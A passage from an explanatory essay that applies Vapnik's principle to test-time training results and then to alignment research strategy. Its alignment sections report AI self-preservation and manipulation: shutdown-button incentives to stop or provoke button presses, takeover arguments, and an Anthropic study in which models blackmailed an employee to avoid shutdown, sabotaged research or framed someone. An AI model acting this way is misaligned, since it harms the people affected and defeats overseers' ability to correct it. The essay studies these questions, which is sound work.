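where k_X lists the similarity of each chosen text to the prompt, K_X is a table of the similarities among the chosen texts, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a constant, set to 0.01 in the main experiments. SIFT adds whichever text lowers this number most, then repeats the calculation.

Suppose the text about Jordan's age has a similarity of 0.8 to the prompt. Choosing it lowers the uncertainty from 1 to 0.37. A second text that repeats the same information also has a similarity of 0.8, but adding it only lowers the uncertainty to 0.36. A text about the children has a similarity of 0.6 to the prompt and 0 to the first text. Adding that one instead lowers the uncertainty to 0.01. A nearest-neighbour search would choose the repetition because it compares each text only with the prompt, not with the other texts.

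Hübotter and colleagues scored the models' predictions of unseen text from the Pile by compressed length in bits per byte, so lower scores are better. The table gives results for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, as percentages of its score without test-time training.

| Text to predict | 50 nearest texts | 50 choices by SIFT | Nearest text 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the Pile | 78.3 | 73.5 | 133.3 |
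| Grant applications | 84.9 | 53.8 | 91.6 |
| Computer code from GitHub | 42.1 | 30.0 | 53.2 |
| Legal texts | 64.1 | 64.0 | 122.4 |

Training 50 times on the single nearest text made predictions worse than no extra training, except on some kinds of text. But repetition is sometimes better than variety. SIFT can choose the same text repeatedly, and on the prompts where it chose only one text, it did much better than training on 50 different neighbours.

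With test-time training, the 3.8-billion-weight Phi-3 also predicted the Pile better than the 14-billion-weight Phi-3 or the 27-billion-weight Gemma-2 did without it. Training on the chosen texts worked at least as well as putting them in the prompt. These results only measure text prediction, and better prediction may not bring equally large gains on practical tasks.

### Training on a single puzzle

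Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, tested the method on problems with right and wrong answers, such as the coloured-grid puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle gives two to seven examples of a grid before and after some change, and the solver must work out the change and apply it to a new grid. Data are scarce in Vapnik's sense because each puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples of it.

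To train on so few examples, the researchers held out each one in turn and had the model predict it from the others. They made more training items, up to 250 per puzzle, by rotating and flipping the grids and swapping their colours. They then trained a small set of additional weights for each puzzle separately. Finally, they had the model solve several transformed versions of the puzzle and took a vote among its answers.

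On the 400 public validation puzzles, test-time training and voting together raised the accuracy of a model with 8 billion weights from 18.3 to 47.1 percent. The same method reached 53 percent when applied to another team's model. Combined with a system that writes programs to solve the puzzles, it reached about 62 percent, compared with 60.2 percent for the average person. On a partly hidden set of puzzles, the combined system scored 47.5 percent.

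Much of the gain depended on general knowledge about the puzzles. In a smaller trial, leaving out the rotations, flips and colour swaps reduced the number of puzzles solved by 55 percent. Those transformations help because a rule that works on a grid usually still works when the grid is turned on its side. The researchers had to supply that knowledge because the few examples in a puzzle don't establish it.

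Akyürek and colleagues also compared training a separate set of additional weights for each task with training one set on all the tasks together, which is close to a direct test of the maxim. With shared weights, the model solved 24 percent fewer ARC puzzles than with separate ones, but it did better on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 mostly verbal reasoning tasks. The researchers think ARC puzzles interfere with each other because they all look alike but follow different rules. In BIG-Bench Hard, the instructions make clear which task is which, and practice at ordering five objects also helps with ordering three.

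Even with separate weights, test-time training raised average accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard to 57.8 percent, from 50.5 percent when the model was only shown ten examples. But accuracy on evaluating logical expressions fell from 85.7 to 80.4 percent, perhaps because that task requires working through steps and the model had already been trained on many similar tasks.

All these methods specialise a pretrained model. Before test-time training on ARC, Akyürek and colleagues also trained their models on many artificial puzzles, and found that the starting model considerably affected the final score. Even the search for related texts relies on general training, because it uses a language model to measure similarity, whereas Bottou and Vapnik could compare only pixels.

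A better general model can also outperform a specialised one. In Akyürek and colleagues' own comparison on ARC, OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose reasoning model, scored 82.8 percent, about 20 points more than their best combination.

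## Whether AI alignment requires solving a general problem first

Vapnik's principle can also serve as advice about which problem to research first. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Researchers in the field have long disagreed about whether they need a general theory of reasoning and agency before they can make powerful systems safe. They don't cite Vapnik, but their arguments have the same form as his principle.

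### Pólya's inventor's paradox

The mathematician George Pólya gave advice that sounds like the opposite of Vapnik's. His "inventor's paradox" is that a more ambitious plan may be more likely to succeed, provided it rests on "some vision of the things beyond those immediately present" (also quoted in *Inventor's Paradox* on the mathematics website Cut the Knot).

One of the page's examples is the claim that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n² is less than 2 for every n. The obvious approach is induction, which means proving the claim for n = 1 and then proving that if it holds for one value of n, it holds for the next. The second step fails because, if we know only that the sum so far is below 2, it might be 1.9999, and the next term might push it over.

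It is easier to prove that the sum is at most 2 − 1/n. For n = 1, both sides equal 1. If the claim holds for n, then adding the next term gives at most

2 − 1/n + 1/(n + 1)².

The new term is smaller than 1/(n(n + 1)), which equals 1/n − 1/(n + 1). So the new sum is below 2 − 1/(n + 1), as the claim requires. We have to prove more at each step, but we also get to assume more, and here the extra assumption is worth the extra work.

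The website's author, Alexander Bogomolny, warns that "more ambitious" need not mean "more general". But the stronger bound is more general in the sense that matters for Vapnik's argument, because proving it also proves the weaker one.

This doesn't contradict Vapnik's principle, which is about scarce data, because neither proof uses data. Both claims already follow from the axioms, and the mathematician needs an idea for how to prove them. A statistician with a hundred observations doesn't get more of them by asking a harder question.

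Alignment researchers seem to lack ideas about what a safe powerful agent would look like, which is the kind of shortage Pólya had in mind. They also seem to lack observations of AI systems that could overpower their developers, which is closer to the kind Vapnik had in mind.

### The case for a theory of agency

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, took the ambitious approach with a programme called "highly reliable agent design". Soares and Fallenstein (2014) make the case for it in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They want a system smarter than people that reliably pursues beneficial goals, and a formal understanding of why anyone should be confident that it will.

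They argue that testing can't provide this confidence. In one experiment they cite, a search program had to design a circuit that produces a regular oscillating signal. It found a design that used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have produced this solution. A system smarter than its designers could find many more such surprises, some of them catastrophic.

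Soares and Fallenstein want to understand both exactly what problem a system is meant to solve and why a practical system can be expected to solve it. Researchers can start on the first now, but the second has to wait until such systems exist.

Soares and Fallenstein use computer chess as their model. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a machine could in principle play perfectly: list every move, every reply and so on to the end of the game, then work backwards to find which first move leads to the best result. No computer can list all those positions. But the description defines what a practical program's shortcuts are meant to approximate, and without it, Soares and Fallenstein argue, it would be hard to justify confidence in any shortcut.

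For general intelligence, the closest thing to Shannon's description is Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that considers every environment a computer program could generate and gives more weight to the simpler ones. It assumes that the predictor is outside the world it is predicting. A real AI runs on a computer inside that world, and Soares and Fallenstein think it is still an open problem how such an agent should learn. It is also unclear how to define an AI's goals when its model of the world can change. If someone asks an AI to make diamonds and defines diamond as an arrangement of atoms, the goal may no longer have a clear meaning once the AI models the world in terms of quantum physics.

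These problems are general because they apply to almost any advanced agent, but they are also simplified. *MIRI's Approach* describes the institute's main way of finding open problems, which is to ask what it couldn't solve "even if the problem were easier". Shannon's ideal player has unlimited computing time, which makes it far easier to describe than a good practical program. So, as with reward models, a more general problem is not always harder.

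The researcher Jessica Taylor explained MIRI's worry by asking where in a system the planning happens. The designers of the Go program AlphaGo understood its search procedure and training, but not what its neural network was doing when it judged a move. If developers don't know how to write good general planning themselves, training may produce it, along with goals nobody chose, inside parts of the system that people don't understand. Taylor added that MIRI's reasons for addressing this worry through particular topics, such as decision theory, were mostly intuitions that were hard to argue for explicitly.

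### Doubts about the programme

Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy, agreed in 2017 that the existing theories were unsatisfying, but doubted that better ones would be of much use. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, quote two of his reasons. The first is that Solomonoff induction and AIXI, an idealised agent built on it, don't seem to have been applicable to real AI systems. The second is that a complete theory might be "too taxing to be usefully applied to any practical AI system".

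Dewey estimated about a 20 percent chance that a mature version of the programme would significantly help if researchers did little other alignment work, and about a 10 percent chance given the alternatives. The most promising alternative, in Dewey's view, was to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Dewey still favoured funding some of MIRI's work, partly because so few other people were doing it.

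Much of the thinking behind that alternative came from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Rice and Manheim attribute to him the view that the details of good reasoning may be "messy", in which case there may be no precise theory of it. Christiano also thought the goal was easier to achieve than MIRI supposed. In his view, an AI needs only a vague understanding of people to know that they would not want it to kill them. If its idea of what they want is roughly right, it will ask before doing anything drastic, and they can correct it.

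Christiano's programme needed a way to split hard thinking into small steps that people could carry out. He argued that a full solution to MIRI's problem would provide such a method, but that the method would not solve MIRI's problem. That would make MIRI's problem the more general of the two in Vapnik's sense. A critic doubted Christiano's argument because a theory of agency might explain how to pursue a precisely stated goal, which is little help to people who can't state their goals precisely.

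Rice and Manheim sorted people's reasons for defending the programme into four arguments. The most modest is that the research has some value for safety, whether or not it is the best use of researchers' time. A stronger one is that researchers are too confused about concepts such as agency to have any hope of aligning advanced AI, and need to become less confused first, even if they never arrive at an exact theory. MIRI compared attempting alignment in this state to trying to reach the Moon without having invented calculus.

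The other two arguments do call for an exact theory, but they differ in how much it has to cover. Let P(x) mean that we can understand and predict, to a satisfactory degree, how the AI system x will act. The two aims are then

∃x P(x), there is at least one advanced system that we understand, and

∀x P(x), we understand every such system.

Researchers could design a system from scratch to fit a theory, or they could look for a theory that works even for systems whose internal reasoning nobody can follow. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for the second approach, although some critics seemed to be attacking it. They did find one researcher outside MIRI, John Wentworth, working towards it.

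Vapnik's principle would favour the first aim, a theory that makes one safe design possible, because it is much less general than a theory of every system. But it may be the wrong target, because people need P(a) where a is whichever system developers actually build. A theory of every system would cover a, while a theory of one safe design helps only if developers adopt that design. If they go on training large neural networks, the useful target lies between the two in generality.

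Whether the theory is an intermediate problem at all depends on the goal. If the goal is a system that behaves safely, a theory of agency is an intermediate step that may or may not help. But Soares and Fallenstein wanted a system that we have good reason to trust before we switch it on, and some of the theory is part of the solution to that problem. They did not want to solve everything in advance, and thought early smarter-than-human systems could do some of the work if people could trust the systems' research. They also thought it risky, though, to delegate a task before understanding what the task was.

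### Carlsmith's narrower target

The argument has since moved from designing agents to training them. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that present methods will give AI systems a complicated mix of strange motives. They say a superintelligence with such motives would take over the world and turn it into something people would find almost worthless.

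Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, accepts much of this. If an AI pursues some long-term outcome as hard as it can, even slightly wrong values could be disastrous. But Carlsmith thinks developers should instead aim for AI systems that follow instructions without "going rogue", for instance by resisting shutdown or seizing power.

The motives that matter most for this are reasons to reject certain actions. An AI that refuses to lie checks whether each action involves lying. It doesn't try to minimise the number of lies in the world, and it would refuse to lie now even if that meant telling five lies later. Carlsmith compares this to recognising pictures of cats, which an image classifier can do reliably enough even if its concept of a cat is not quite ours. Producing the most cat-like image possible tests the concept much more severely, because optimising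 for it exaggerates any flaw.

AI systems with quite different motives could reject the same dangerous actions, just as very different densities can have the same best boundary. This is close to Vapnik's reason for estimating boundaries rather than densities.

The comparison is imperfect, because perfect values are not strictly a more general target than safe instruction-following. Carlsmith points out that an AI with exactly the right long-term values would probably take over too, since it could then do more good. That would achieve a good future without keeping the AI under human control. So the two sides are partly arguing about different targets, and evidence about how hard each one is to reach can't settle which to want.

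Carlsmith also admits that some AI systems will have to pursue long-term goals, because people will tell them to. An AI told to make money for ten years without lying has a reason to look for ways of misleading people that don't quite count as lies. Giving the rule against lying more weight helps only up to a point, since an AI that cares too much about never lying may be too cautious to be useful.

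For this reason, Carlsmith relies on limiting what AI systems can do as well as what they want to do, and is most hopeful about systems of intermediate ability, which could help make the next generation safe. Carlsmith considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives in anything smarter than people, and hopes AI research assistants will find a way to avoid doing so.

### The case that narrower solutions fail

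Yudkowsky and Soares's side had already argued against narrower targets of this kind in the book's online supplement, which Carlsmith's essay criticises. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reprints the relevant parts. A corrigible AI lets people correct it, including by changing its goals or shutting it down.

The supplement's main example is an AI with a shutdown button. Let U₁ be a score for how well the AI follows instructions, and U₂ a score for how cleanly it shuts down. The AI should maximise U₁ until someone presses the button, and U₂ after that. But if it maximises only U₁ before then, it has an incentive to stop anyone from pressing the button.

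Giving the AI a single score that equals U₁ if nobody has pressed the shutdown button and U₂ if somebody has does not reliably solve the problem. If the AI expects to get 10 by following instructions and 6 by shutting down, it will still try to stop people from pressing the button. If its designers rescale U₂ so that shutting down is also worth 10, it has no preference until its prospects change. After a setback that lowers the value of following instructions to 7, it would gain by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by frightening them.

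MIRI ran workshops on this problem with various mathematicians, but nobody found a really good solution. The supplement takes this as a sign that corrigibility conflicts with how effective planning works, because solving hard problems means finding ways around obstacles, including safeguards.

This evidence is about agents that maximise a score, and its implications for other systems are less clear. Carlsmith suspects that corrigibility consists of rejecting certain actions, and so fits poorly into a framework in which every agent maximises one consistent score over time. The supplement's answer is that if a natural design for correctable AI existed, we would expect to see some trace of it in simple models.

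The supplement also gives a reason to want the general theory even if developers end up training their systems on examples. Someone who knows only a few sums, such as 2 + 7 = 9 and 12 + 4 = 16, will have trouble working out what examples would teach addition in general, or how to check that a system has learned it.

It also argues that developers can only test an AI safely while it is too weak to take over, but they need to know how it will behave once it is strong enough. Similarly, making Bob the pretend dictator of a town where people can still throw him out shows little about how he would behave with an army.

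Vapnik's guarantees for direct methods don't apply here, because they assume that the examples and the new cases come from the same source. But a general theory has no observations of the new cases either. The supplement concedes that any prediction about a superintelligence would depend on an untested theory of how minds change as they become more capable. It concludes that nobody should be rushing to build one.

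Carlsmith replies that the gap may be smaller than the book suggests. Developers could increase an AI's abilities only in settings where it has no chance of going rogue, then test and train it further at the new level before giving it more freedom. Its first dangerous situation might look much like situations it had already faced. Whether developers would be this careful and whether the AI would behave honestly during the tests are separate questions. Carlsmith is very worried about the second.

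### An experiment on narrow and broad training

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have tested how far narrow and broad training carry over in current systems. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with fictional scenarios that tempt an AI to misbehave. In one, an AI that handles a company's email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models blackmailed the employee. Anthropic's shorter account of the work, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that Claude Opus 4, an earlier model, did so up to 96 percent of the time.

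The most direct remedy was to train on similar scenarios. The researchers generated tens of thousands of them, kept only responses in which the AI resisted temptation, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the resulting transcripts. In another version, they instructed the model to discuss its values when it wrote the responses, then removed those instructions before training.

They also tried a less direct approach, the "difficult advice" data, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The table shows how often the resulting models misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

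| Additional training | Tokens of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, AI resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, AI also discusses its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice data matched the best direct training with about 1/28 of the text. The models also went through a separate automated audit for a wider range of bad behaviour. Training on similar scenarios did not improve the audit results, and the model trained on advice had the best overall score of those compared.

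The publicly released Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the same pattern. It was trained on scenarios like the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in very different situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's own score means less than it seems to, because that model was also trained on similar scenarios.

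The breadth of the advice data can't be the whole explanation. In the last stage of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When Kutasov and colleagues left out that step, misbehaviour rose to 19 percent, barely better than with no extra training. The rewritten answers therefore contained guidance that the plain refusals lacked, so the two datasets differed in information as well as breadth.

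In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI, none of which were aimed at the test. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. Improvements from this kind of training also lasted through later reinforcement learning.

This does not count against Vapnik's principle, because the researchers wanted good behaviour in general. Training on scenarios similar to the test would have been the direct approach only if their goal had been a good test score. For a narrow fault, such as weakness to a particular trick for getting round a model's safeguards, Kutasov and colleagues still think it sensible to train on the fault itself.

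The experiment is only indirect evidence about research strategy, because it compares sets of training data. Nobody had to solve decision theory or define agency first, and the constitution is written in ordinary language. That gives some support to Carlsmith's hope that good behaviour can carry over without a theory of why it does. The narrow training failed to carry over, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect of fixes that only look good in training. Kutasov and colleagues experimented mostly on small and mid-sized Claude models, and say they don't know whether the methods will keep working as models become more capable.
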